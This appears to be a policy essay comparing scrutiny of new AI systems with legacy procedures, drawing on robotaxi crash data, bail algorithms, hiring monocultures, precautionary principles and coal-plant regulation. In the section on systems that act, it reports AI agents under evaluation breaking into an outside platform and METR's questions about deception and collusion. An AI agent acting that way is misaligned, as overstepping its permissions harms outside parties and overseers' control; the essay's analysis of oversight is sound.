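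Other philosophers reject the claim that people and machines are equally opaque. They argue, in part, that giving a reason changes how a person behaves afterwards. An official who says that income was decisive will feel some pressure to treat the next applicant the same way, so the explanation helps others predict future decisions even if it was not quite true when the official gave it. Software that generates an explanation for a model's output does not change how the model behaves afterwards. This difference is relevant, but its size is an empirical question, and the British loan examiners who rejected immigrants whose loans would have been profitable show that people are not always consistent.

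Both sides of the dispute compare machines with people. The charge of a double standard is much weaker if an AI system would replace a scorecard, because anyone can read a scorecard's points. When a lender gives up a readable procedure for an unreadable one, a regulator can reasonably ask what applicants get in return.

### Driverless cars and human drivers

Driverless cars offer an unusually good comparison, since crashes are easier to count than unfair refusals. California checks them far more heavily than it checks people, who need only a short road test to get a licence. Under rules the state approved in April 2026, a company must test its cars with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy them. The minimum for light vehicles is 50,000 miles at each stage (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*).

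Even 50,000 miles without an injury crash is little evidence that a car is safe. If a car has r injury crashes per million miles, its chance of having none in m million miles is e^(−rm). Human drivers have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles in the cities where the robotaxi company Waymo operates. An equally dangerous car would have an 83% chance of finishing a 50,000-mile stage without one, and a car ten times as dangerous would have a 15% chance. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are safer than human drivers, a company would need about 800,000 miles without an injury crash, or about 14 million without a crash that seriously injured or killed anyone. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from cars already carrying passengers.

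By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the figure for human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The company chose the method, but its crash counts come from reports that federal rules require, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. The method favors Waymo by adjusting the human figure upward, because drivers don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's injury crash rate would still be about 74% lower.

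*Rise of the machines: crash experiences of highly automated vehicles and human drivers* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body. The researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police, instead of estimating how many crashes people fail to report. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million miles to the end of 2024, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. They had 81% fewer injury crashes. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a reduction of 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco.

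Two methods with different weaknesses give nearly the same answer on injuries, so it's unlikely that either method created the result. Both, however, depend on mileage that Waymo supplied, and nobody can repeat the comparison for its competitors, which don't publish their mileage. About half the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. Deaths are still too rare to compare, since the human rate in the IIHS study would produce only about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles.

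People can also disagree about which human drivers to compare the cars with. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and Teoh and colleagues caution that beating it does not make a car "safe". Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) criticizes the human standard in its headline. For the replacement argument, the right baseline is whoever would otherwise have driven the passenger. That may often be a sober taxi driver, but Waymo says no public data are good enough for a comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers.

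Robotaxis could also add traffic, as Robodebt added debts. Waymo argues that total driving would have to rise by over 80% before its cars caused a net increase in crashes. Its own figures support a stronger claim for the human-driven trips it replaces, since 5.6 miles in a Waymo produce as many injury crashes as one mile with a human driver. But for a passenger who would otherwise have taken a train, nearly all the risk is new.

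In November 2026, California banned Waymo from its freeways. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered a construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, and that another had appeared to try to get around police who were slowing traffic. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective action, according to *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (KQED, 2026). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles will lift the ban when Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo responded that the Route 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

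The freeway ban looks like a double standard, because California would never close its freeways to all human drivers after four of them behaved this way. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, said in July that people should judge these cars by data from millions of miles and not by "a single viral video", Smart Cities Dive reported. But the safety figures don't settle the matter, because both the Waymo and the IIHS comparisons leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles for a reliable result.

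A person who drives into roadworks reveals a fault in one driver, and the state can suspend that person's licence. Waymo's cars share their software, so three of them making the same mistake suggests a fault in the fleet, and the company's permit is the closest thing to a licence. The DMV also acted after an earlier fix had failed, so it had evidence about this system, not just suspicion of a new technology. For a full comparison, the DMV would need to know how often Waymo's cars and human drivers enter work zones per million freeway miles, and their freeway crash rates. If Waymo's cars were much safer on freeways overall, the bar could protect construction workers and still increase total injuries by putting passengers back in cars with human drivers.

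### Judges and bail

Bail decisions are harder to compare than crashes. After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) tested whether software could make this decision better than judges, using records of about 758,000 defendants in New York City from 2008 to 2013. They trained a model of many decision trees to predict who would miss a court date, the only risk judges were supposed to consider under New York law. The model used the charge and the defendant's age and criminal record, but not race.

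Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. In a simulation, following the model's ranking reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no more missed dates.

Those two headline figures partly depend on guesses, because researchers can see whether defendants miss court dates only if judges release them. The model would free some defendants whom judges had jailed, and its predictions for them are based on released defendants with similar records. But judges also see things that aren't in the records. If they jail people who seem evasive in court, those people may be riskier than the model predicts. Lenders have the same problem, since they never learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

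Kleinberg and colleagues reduced the problem by using the almost random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 defendants out of 100 and a strict judge releases 80 out of a similar 100. Researchers can have the model pick the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, then compare missed court dates among the remaining 80 with those among the strict judge's 80. They know the outcomes for both groups because the judges released everyone in them. By this method, the model could match the strict judges' reduction in missed dates by jailing only about half as many additional people. The method can't show what would happen if the model released people whom even lenient judges jail.

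This is good evidence that a court could block an improvement if it demanded proof that software works but never examined its judges' decisions. It is weaker evidence about what happens when a court adopts software, because the judge still decides. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) studied Kentucky, which in 2011 required judges to consider a risk score. Releases rose only a little, and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also rose. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) randomly varied whether a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, saw a score, and found that showing it had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

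Judges may lose much of an algorithm's benefit when they overrule it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. Testing the algorithm alone would therefore overstate the procedure's safety in most courtrooms and understate it in a few, so a court needs to test the judge and the algorithm together.

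The field studies also don't test the model that Kleinberg and colleagues built, which was used only in their simulations. Kentucky and Dane County used points tables, which a law limited to AI might not cover.

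## Precautionary reasons to check new systems harder

People who want regulators to check new AI systems harder than old procedures deny that this is a double standard, because they think the two differ in ways that matter. Their case has five premises:

1. Less evidence exists about a new system.
2. One system used everywhere repeats the same error everywhere.
3. Learned models are harder to inspect.
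4. Some new systems can act in ways that no earlier procedure could.
5. Correcting a system early is cheaper than correcting it late.

The premises are largely independent, so an objection to one leaves the others standing.

### One mistake in a hundred

Suppose a regulator tests a new AI agent on 100 loan applications with known right answers, and the agent gets one wrong. Auditors have already checked 10,000 of the old scorecard's decisions and found 100 mistakes. Both records suggest an error rate of 1%, but they don't support it equally well. The usual way to express the difference is a 95% confidence interval, the range of error rates reasonably compatible with the result. Its upper end is the rate p at which so few mistakes would occur only 2.5% of the time. For the agent, that means solving

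(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ + 100p(1 − p)⁹⁹ = 0.025

where the first term is the chance of no mistakes and the second is the chance of exactly one. The answer is about 5.4%. The same method gives about 1.2% for the scorecard. If the lender decides 100,000 applications a year, the agent could plausibly make 5,400 mistakes and the scorecard only 1,200.

Uncertainty about the agent makes testing it more useful, even though uncertainty alone doesn't make it more dangerous. As a critic could point out, the agent might just as well be better than it looks, since the lower end of its interval is 0.03%, compared with 0.8% for the scorecard. But a regulator with a limited budget still learns more by testing the agent. If the regulator tried another 1,000 cases on each and both got 1% wrong, the agent's upper limit would fall from 5.4% to about 1.8%, while the scorecard's would stay at about 1.2%.

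This assumes that somebody checked those 10,000 decisions. A lender may have used a scorecard for twenty years without ever finding out how many of the people it refused would have repaid, in which case the scorecard's error rate could be almost anything. The staff's familiarity with the scorecard is not evidence that it is accurate.

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, notes that people tolerate familiar risks, such as driving, far more readily than unfamiliar risks of the same size. He allows that caution can make sense when nobody can put a probability on a new risk, but thinks that people's concern about new risks goes well beyond this.

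Familiar technologies can go unexamined for a long time. Parson observes in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that nearly all the hardest environmental disputes of the past half century began when scientists found a new way in which something already in use did harm. Chlorofluorocarbons were in commercial use before chemists worked out in the 1970s that they destroy ozone. Scientists found in the 1960s that some organic chemicals build up in animals, and in the 1990s that the same chemicals disrupt hormones at much lower concentrations. Parson expects a newly discovered kind of harm to be a better predictor of trouble than a new technology.

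Years of use can rule out glaring failures, because people would complain if a lender's scorecard refused nearly everyone or charged some customers double. But it can still leave the rate of wrongful refusals unknown, because a person who is wrongly refused sees only one decision and can't tell whether the lender makes such mistakes 1% or 5% of the time.

### The same mistake everywhere

Officials make mistakes too, but different officials tend to make different ones. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 3% of creditworthy applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three would refuse about 27 in a million creditworthy applicants. If they share one model, all three would refuse the same 30,000. Each lender's error rate is 3% in both cases, so a regulator who tested the lenders one at a time would see no difference.

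The best data on whether this happens come from hiring. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all used the same vendor, pymetrics. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each position, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The model then recommends some applicants, and employers typically reject the rest.

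On average, the models rejected 41.8% of applications. If ten models each rejected applicants independently at that rate, fewer than 2 applicants in 10,000 would be rejected by all ten. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten. My comparison is rough because the models differ in strictness, but Bommasani and colleagues also found that more applicants were rejected everywhere they applied than chance would produce. Some employers shared a model, so an applicant rejected by one was also rejected by the other. The vendor also stored each applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one bad session could hurt an applicant's chances at several employers with different models.

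Repeated rejection isn't always a mistake, because some people may be unsuited to all ten jobs. The study did not measure whether the games predict performance at work. Its comparison with ordinary hiring is also weaker than it looks. In an earlier study, researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies, and the pattern of rejections was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce. But researchers in such studies usually invent similar applicants on purpose, so few of them would deserve rejection everywhere, while real applicants vary more. Better evidence comes from a simulation in which Bommasani and colleagues ran every applicant through every model. Every applicant would have received a recommendation from at least one model. To bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, however, applicants would have to apply for 25 positions, compared with 10 if the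 decisions were independent.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) object in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that a shared algorithm need not leave more people without work. If the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people who miss out. Suppose A, B and C apply to two firms that will each hire one person. A shared algorithm can rank them in six ways, and C comes last in two of these. If each firm has its own algorithm, there are 36 pairs of rankings and C misses out in 12, so C's chance of unemployment is one in three either way.

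This argument works better for jobs than for loans or benefits. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared algorithm would exclude more people if every firm hired anyone who scored above a fixed threshold, because the number of jobs would then vary. The same applies to a lender that approves everyone above a cutoff and to a welfare office, which owes a benefit to everyone who qualifies.

Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the objection that a shared algorithm wastes information. When firms judge separately, one may notice a good candidate another overlooked. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 proof that firms sharing an algorithm may hire weaker applicants than firms that each use an independent but less accurate method. According to *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), everyone can end up worse off even if the shared algorithm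 is better than any alternative available to each firm. A regulator who compared the new system with the old one at a single firm would see only an improvement. One remedy is to combine many algorithms into one, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether firms could do this in practice.

How far an error spreads depends on how widely organisations use a system, not on whether the system is new or counts as AI. Australia's Robodebt scheme repeated one arithmetic mistake hundreds of thousands of times without any AI. A scorecard that most lenders buy from the same supplier can also repeat an error on a scale that a new model at one small lender can't.

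### Reading a model and testing it

Unlike a scorecard, a complex learned model may have thousands of parameters, none of which means much alone, so reading it seldom reveals a fault.

An inspector can test a model in ways they can't test a person. A model can decide last year's 10,000 loan applications again in minutes with only the applicants' ages changed, which no loan officer could do. Bommasani and colleagues relied on this speed when they ran every applicant through every hiring model. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when it comes from one algorithm than when it comes from many firms' separate rankings.

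However, tests find only the problems that testers look for. American guidance on employment discrimination treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below four-fifths of the most-selected group's rate and the gap is statistically significant. Researchers at pymetrics had looked at all applications together and found no such gap. Bommasani and colleagues also found none in the totals, where the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White ones, a ratio of 0.90. But when they examined each position separately, as the guidance requires, about 11% of the positions with enough data failed the test for Black applicants. About 26% of Black applicants' applications had gone to those positions. These gaps appeared even though the models used only game results and the vendor had tried to remove bias from each model.

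The researchers could do this because pymetrics shared its data with them under an agreement that gave it no veto over their findings. Most outsiders, including Coots and colleagues in their lending audit, have no such access. If a model is hard to interpret, that is a stronger reason to require its owner to let independent testers use it than to keep the model out of use, particularly if the alternative is an official whom nobody can test in this way.

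Regulators have also managed dangerous systems that nobody could fully analyse. Parson's examples are nuclear power and civil aviation, where accidents can happen in too many ways for engineers to calculate reliably. Safety came instead from backup equipment, training, close monitoring, and a small number of expert operators. Parson counts both as successes but admits that a few decades may be too short to judge the risk of rare disasters. AI lacks some of these advantages, because thousands of lenders and employers can buy a model and few of them have anything like an airline's safety department.

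### Systems that act

A credit model takes facts about an applicant and returns a number. The number may be badly wrong, but the model can't send an email, open an account or log in to another company's computers. An AI agent can do whatever its tools and permissions allow, including things nobody planned. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, an outside platform for sharing AI models, according to the evaluator METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

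A person could have done this, though a scorecard could not, so the claim that no earlier procedure could act in this way is too strong where an agent replaces an official. Employers have long relied on supervision, contracts and the threat of prosecution to stop staff from abusing their access. These work partly because people have jobs and liberty to lose. An agent has neither, and a firm can run hundreds of copies at once. Copies may also behave alike when variety would be safer. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* cites experiments by Ballestero and colleagues in which language models kept making similar choices even when different ones earned higher rewards, while people learned to differ.

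One incident can't show how often agents misbehave, and this one happened during an evaluation rather than in a bank's routine work. Still, it shows that agents can go well beyond their assigned task, a tendency that the usual tests for a credit model would not detect. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks an investigation of such behaviour should find out, among other things, which safeguards were active, whether the agents tried to deceive people or colluded, whether they would have done worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Hardly any of these questions makes sense for a credit model, which only produces a score.

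The danger from agents therefore doesn't justify extra scrutiny of credit models, although other reasons may. Agents also aren't all equally dangerous. If a lender's agent can only read an application and answer "approve" or "refuse", it is much like a credit model. If it can also write to applicants, search the web and move money, the lender needs to know what it might do with that access. The relevant difference is what a system can access, which a legal definition of AI doesn't measure.

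Parson warns more generally about technologies that are hard to define, including artificial intelligence. When one name covers many different capabilities, people argue about the name and overlook differences in risk, and the resulting rules can cover both too much and too little. A law that required credit models to undergo tests designed for agents would cover too much. The guidance for American banks covers too little, since it includes regression scorecards but leaves out agents.

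### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge argued in 1980 that a technology is easy to control when it is new, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to choose the right rules. By the time people understand the harms, businesses and customers depend on the technology and resist changing it. This problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, is the main argument for checking systems before organisations come to rely on them. A hospital that finds a fault in a sepsis alarm during a trial can decline to buy it. After the purchase, the hospital may have to retrain its staff and find a replacement while patients still need monitoring.

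Taken literally, the dilemma means control is hopeless because knowledge always comes too late. Parson rejects this version because rich democracies have brought many kinds of pollution under control, though usually late. They put millions of dirty cars on the road before starting to clean them up. Control was easier when a new technology did harm in a familiar way. If a factory uses an entirely new process but emits a known pollutant, regulators already know what to measure. Control was harder when the harm depended on how people would use the technology, as with smartphones.

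By this standard, a new credit model should be fairly easy to regulate, because wrongful refusal, overcharging and discrimination are old harms that regulators know how to look for, even if the technique may be new. Agents with wide permissions are harder to regulate, because their effects depend on what people connect them to.

Early rules also carry risks. A regulator who knows little may guard against the wrong danger, and a bad rule can be as hard to remove as a bad technology. Parson therefore argues that early controls should be easy to tighten, loosen or redirect as knowledge improves. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein 2006) makes a similar case using the idea of an option from finance. If a harm may be irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay to keep the ability to prevent it later.

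A lender could keep the option of returning to its old scorecard by maintaining it for two years after switching to a new model. Suppose this costs £200,000 and the new model has a 10% chance of proving seriously harmful. If a quick return to the scorecard would then save borrowers £5 million, the option is worth £500,000 on average, more than it costs. These figures are invented, and switching back would save borrowers nothing if the old scorecard were just as harmful as the faulty model.

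The dilemma doesn't justify leaving legacy procedures alone. Because they are already hard to change, a regulator may reasonably start with new systems, where the same effort achieves more. But an old procedure that nobody has checked may have been doing harm for years, and waiting won't make it easier to correct.

### Whether precaution forbids everything

Arguments like these often appeal to the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act against a possible harm before anyone has proved it. Sunstein borrows the legal scholar Richard Stewart's list of four versions of the principle, which require very different things of a lender with a new AI system.

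| Version | What it requires | What it might mean for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion | Uncertainty about harm must not prevent regulation | The regulator may demand tests before anyone has proved harm |
| Margin of safety | Limits must be stricter than the level at which harm appears | If harm appears at a 5% error rate, the limit might be 3% |
| Best available technology | Users must adopt the best safeguards unless they can show there is no appreciable risk | The lender must use the best available checks for bias |
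| Prohibitory | Nobody may proceed without showing that there is no appreciable risk | The lender can't use the system until it has shown this |

Sunstein does not object to the mildest version of the precautionary principle and suggests that the response should grow with the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, stronger evidence might justify public disclosure, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. Sunstein criticizes the strong version, which demands regulation whenever harm is possible, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high.

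Sunstein objects that the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, whereas the more common complaint is that it is too expensive. A ban on nuclear power prevents nuclear accidents but may lead a country to burn more coal. Lengthy drug trials protect patients from bad drugs but also deny them good ones. A lender that rejects a new model to avoid its mistakes is left with the mistakes its officials make. If any possible harm rules out a choice, the lender can neither adopt the model nor keep the officials.

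Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people ignore some of the risks. One reason they do so is loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one would enjoy an equal gain. People measure losses against the status quo, so they count an applicant whom the new model wrongly refuses as a loss, but count one whom the old procedure wrongly refuses and the new model would have approved as only a missed gain.

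Defenders reply that hardly anyone holds the principle Sunstein attacks. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the objection assumes that any risk at all triggers precaution, and that the risks of acting and not acting are about equal. Most versions apply only to severe harm, and in past cases such as asbestos one side's risks were usually much greater. Sunstein's objection still has some force, because regulators can't tell which side's risks are greater without studying both the new system and the legacy procedure.

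The more ambitious reply limits precaution to catastrophic or irreversible harm. Its usual rule is maximin, which selects the option with the best worst outcome. Used everywhere, maximin is absurdly timid. Given one option worth either 7 or 6 and another worth either 15 or 5, it selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore restricts it to cases that meet four conditions:

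- Nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities.
- People care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to unacceptable outcomes.
- Those outcomes are realistic.

A credit model doesn't meet these conditions. Lenders can estimate its error rate by testing it, and borrowers care about the cheaper loans it might bring. Its mistakes can do lasting damage to individuals, but a lender that monitors the model can usually stop it before the damage becomes catastrophic. An agent with access to many organisations' computers comes closer to meeting them. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how often such agents will exceed their permissions, and the Hugging Face incident shows that serious harm is a realistic possibility. But many people care a great deal about what agents could do for them, so it is debatable whether agents meet the condition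 about gains.

Sunstein came to accept special precautions against catastrophe, but warned that irreversible harm may result from taking precautions as well as from not taking them, and that eliminating the worst case sometimes causes more serious problems than it solves. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the precautionary principle to existential threats from AI and distinguishes a duty to regulate from permission to do so. Someone could accept that regulators may restrict powerful agents and still deny that they must.

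For ordinary lending and hiring, the guidelines that the European Commission published in 2000 are more useful. According to EUR-Lex's summary, *The precautionary principle*, precautionary measures should be proportionate, non-discriminatory and consistent with measures already taken in similar situations. Officials should weigh the drawbacks of acting against those of not acting, and revise the measures as the science develops. They may require a producer to prove that there is no danger, but only case by case and never for products in general. These guidelines don't bind the lawmakers who wrote the AI Act, but exempting one of two identical hiring systems seems to conflict with the requirement of consistency.

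### Rules that come too late

Sunstein worries that regulators will be too hard on new risks. Wansley's cases point to the opposite danger, that agencies wait until an industry is strong enough to resist them. Limiting precaution to catastrophes would not solve this problem, because fracking and e-cigarettes, the cases of delay Wansley documents most fully, threatened serious but not catastrophic harm.

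Wansley agrees with Sunstein that the precautionary principle gives no clear answer when a technology both creates and reduces risks, as driverless cars do. They disagree about whether it is safe to wait for better evidence. During the wait, the public gets used to the technology. Wansley imagines a discovery that mobile phones cause cancer, though there is no evidence that they do. In 1990, when the United States had about 5 million subscribers, the government could probably have restricted the phones. Today the public would resist restrictions even if no company lobbied against them.

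Opinions about a new technology can also become polarized as people learn about it. Wansley cites an experiment on nanotechnology by Kahan and colleagues, in which people who read only a brief description gave similar answers about its risks and benefits whatever their cultural outlook. Among those who read two paragraphs about the risks and benefits, 86% of people with a hierarchical and individualist outlook thought the benefits were greater, compared with 23% of people with an egalitarian and communitarian outlook. If opinion about AI follows the same course, regulators may find it easier to agree on tests before people have taken sides.

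Delay can also hurt a good technology. Wansley suggests that a dramatic crash in the early days of passenger flight might have led to restrictions that did more harm than good. Early limits could therefore protect careful companies from the public reaction to a careless competitor's accident.

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), Sunstein warns that politicians may delay without good reason when precautions cost money now but their benefits are far in the future. So someone can believe both that the public overreacts to new risks and that governments act on some of them too late.

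AI regulation only partly fits Wansley's account. The American bank guidance left out fast-changing agents, which is the kind of delay Wansley describes. European lawmakers, by contrast, passed the AI Act early, though they then postponed its high-risk duties. There is no proof in either case that the industry has since become too strong to regulate. Wansley also chose three technologies that agencies had failed to regulate, so those examples can't show how often agencies act in time.

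Wansley proposes letting agencies restrict a new technology for a limited period while they run experiments, after which they must either make a rule or lift the restriction. Wansley doubts that such experiments would be feasible or ethical for catastrophic risks, so they would not suit the most dangerous agents, but they would suit lending well. A regulator could have a new model decide a random share of applications while officials decided the rest. If the lender also approved a small random sample of the people whom the model or the officials would have refused, it would learn how many of them repaid, which its ordinary records can't show. The experiment would measure the officials' mistakes as well as the model's, providing the evidence that is usually missing about the older procedure.

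## Whether strict rules for the new keep the old in use

An organisation can avoid costly checks on a new system by keeping its old one. If enough organisations do so, a rule meant to reduce harm could increase it. Economists worked out this argument for cars and factories in the early 1980s, when Huber was making a similar complaint about food additives and chemicals. Much of the later evidence comes from American coal plants. It is fairly good evidence that exempting old equipment keeps it running, but much weaker evidence that strict rules for new equipment do more harm than no rule at all.

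### Why owners keep old machines

Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, reviewed research on rules that are stricter for newer equipment. For cars, the review relies on a model by the economist Gruenspecht, in which the owner of a broken-down car scraps it if

value in working order − scrap value < cost of repair

Suppose a car would be worth $1,000 in working order and $200 as scrap, and the repair costs $900. The owner would spend $900 to gain $800, so the car goes to the scrapyard. Then the government sets a strict emission standard for new cars, which raises their price. Some buyers turn to used cars, and this one would now sell for $1,200 once repaired. The owner would now spend $900 to gain $1,000, so the car goes back on the road without the equipment the new standard requires.

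Much the same happens in factories and power stations. An owner keeps a machine until maintaining it costs as much as it earns. Suppose a machine earns $100,000 a year, and maintenance costs $10,000 in the first year and $5,000 more each year after that. The owner would keep it until year 19. If a strict rule discourages competitors from building new machines, the price of the product rises. If the higher price brings in an extra $20,000 a year, the owner would keep the old machine until year 23. Replacing the machine would also end its exemption from the rule, which gives the owner another reason to keep it.

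### When total harm rises

Keeping old equipment for longer doesn't always increase total harm, because the rule also makes the new equipment cleaner. Suppose that without the rule people would use N new units, each doing harm h_new. The rule reduces the harm from each new unit by d, but it also leads people to use old units, each doing harm h_old, in place of s of the new ones. Total harm is then

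- without the rule: N × h_new
- with the rule: s × h_old + (N − s) × (h_new − d)

Subtracting the first line from the second shows that harm rises when

s(h_old − h_new) > (N − s)d

A strict rule for new systems increases total harm if the extra harm from units that switch to the old procedure exceeds the harm the rule prevents in units that keep the new system. For example, 1,000 units might use a new system that causes a harm of 2 per unit, compared with 5 under the old procedure. If the rule reduces the new system's harm by 0.5 per unit, each switch adds 3 to total harm and each unit that keeps the new system subtracts 0.5. Total harm then rises if 143 or more units switch.

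Dividing by N gives the share of units that must switch before the rule backfires, d / (h_old − h_new + d). It depends heavily on how much worse the old equipment is and how much good the rule does:

| Harm from old unit | Harm from new unit | Reduction from the rule | Share that must switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 14% |
| 5 | 2 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.1 | 3% |
| 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 50% |
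| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | Harm can't rise |

If the old equipment is no worse than the new, switching to it can cancel the rule's benefit at most, and can't raise total harm above what it would have been without the rule. If the old equipment is better, switching to it reduces harm. This would have happened if a strict rule had led the Australian government to keep its staff and abandon Robodebt.

Tightening a rule changes both d and s, so a stricter rule can be worse than a mild one. In the main example, suppose a mild rule reduces harm by 0.5 per new unit and causes 100 units to switch to the old procedure. Total harm then falls from 2,000 to 1,850. If a stricter rule reduces harm by 1 per new unit but causes 300 units to switch, total harm rises to 2,200. Stavins describes the same pattern for pollution as a possibility that depends on the facts of each case.

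### Gruenspecht's forecast for cars

Gruenspecht applied the model to the American emission standards for 1981 cars, combining estimates of how buyers and owners respond to car prices with a separate figure for how much the standards added to the cost of a car. According to Stavins, Gruenspecht found that the standards reduced new car sales by 2% to 5% over the first five years. Carbon monoxide emissions were about 1% higher for the first four years than they would have been without the tighter standards, and hydrocarbon emissions were up to 2% higher. Nitrogen oxide emissions were lower throughout.

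The increases were temporary, because even well-maintained cars wear out. After six years, emissions of all three pollutants were below the level expected without the standards. By 1990, carbon monoxide was 4.5% lower and hydrocarbons were 15% lower. The study appeared in 1982, so most of these figures must be forecasts. They show that the mechanism was large enough to matter in a realistic model, but not that the air became dirtier.

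Gruenspecht also found that paying owners $250 to scrap 15-year-old cars would reduce pollution more than the standards did. Gruenspecht later studied a California requirement that manufacturers include some zero-emission vehicles in their 1998 sales. Manufacturers would have spread the cost over all their cars, reducing new car sales by 2% to 3%. The extra pollution from older cars would have exceeded the reduction from the electric ones. In the condition above, d was very small because a few electric cars hardly changed the average new car's emissions.

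### Coal plants that outlived their exemption's purpose

Congress created a programme called New Source Review in 1977. It effectively required large new coal boilers to have scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the exhaust, but exempted existing boilers unless their owners modified them in a way that increased emissions. In the 2022 working paper *Still your grandfather's boiler*, Bialek, Gregory and colleagues cite official estimates that a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost between $25 million and $150 million to install. Permits for new coal boilers also took an average of 496 days between 2002 and 2014.

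Lawmakers expected the exemption to matter less as old plants closed. People then thought a coal boiler would last about 30 years, but over 40% of those operating in 1977 were still operating in 2018. This is partly because, as the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air* explains, engineers could by the early 1980s refurbish a plant well enough to keep it in regular use, and refurbishing became more attractive than building a new plant with full pollution controls. Duke Energy, for example, replaced or redesigned parts of old boilers between 1988 and 2000, although the work cost several times the original price of the whole generating unit.

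In the final version of the boiler study, Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues (2025) estimate how much of this survival was due to the exemption. Simply comparing exempt and regulated boilers would be misleading, because exempt boilers are mostly older. But Congress and regulators brought different kinds of boiler into the programme at different times. Large boilers at electric utilities came first and industrial boilers followed in the 1980s, so an industrial boiler built in 1980 could escape a requirement that applied to a utility boiler of the same age. The researchers also collected individual states' sulphur rules, to avoid confusing their effects with those of the federal exemption.

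They found that the exemption reduced a boiler's chance of closing in any given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, which implies a fall from 4% to 1.6%. If those rates stayed constant, 44% of regulated boilers would still be running after 20 years, compared with 72% of exempt ones. Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year, or 48 days. A scrubber is expensive to run, so a company with both kinds of boiler has a reason to use the dirtier one more.

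The researchers put the damage from the extra sulphur dioxide at up to $2.5 billion a year. This figure is less certain than the effects on closures and running hours. The 2022 draft put it at up to $65 billion, even though it estimated smaller effects on both. More importantly, the researchers compare the exemption with a world in which old boilers had to meet the same requirements as new ones. Old boilers would then have closed sooner, run less and emitted less per hour, and the damage estimate includes all three effects. The $2.5 billion figure is therefore a good estimate of what the exemption cost, but it doesn't show that the country would have had cleaner air without New Source Review.

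Evidence from other countries also suggests that such exemptions delay closures. *Vintage differentiated regulations and plant survival* (Coysh, Johnstone and colleagues, 2019), a study for the OECD, examined coal-fired generating units in 31 countries between 1962 and 2012. It measured the difference between each country's emission limits for new and existing plants, and used survival analysis, which estimates how the chance of closing changes as a unit ages. Bialek and colleagues report that plants retired significantly later where the difference was greater. Countries with large differences may also have had other reasons to keep coal plants open, such as rising demand for electricity, and a later closure doesn't by itself show that total pollution increased.

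### The fear of triggering a review

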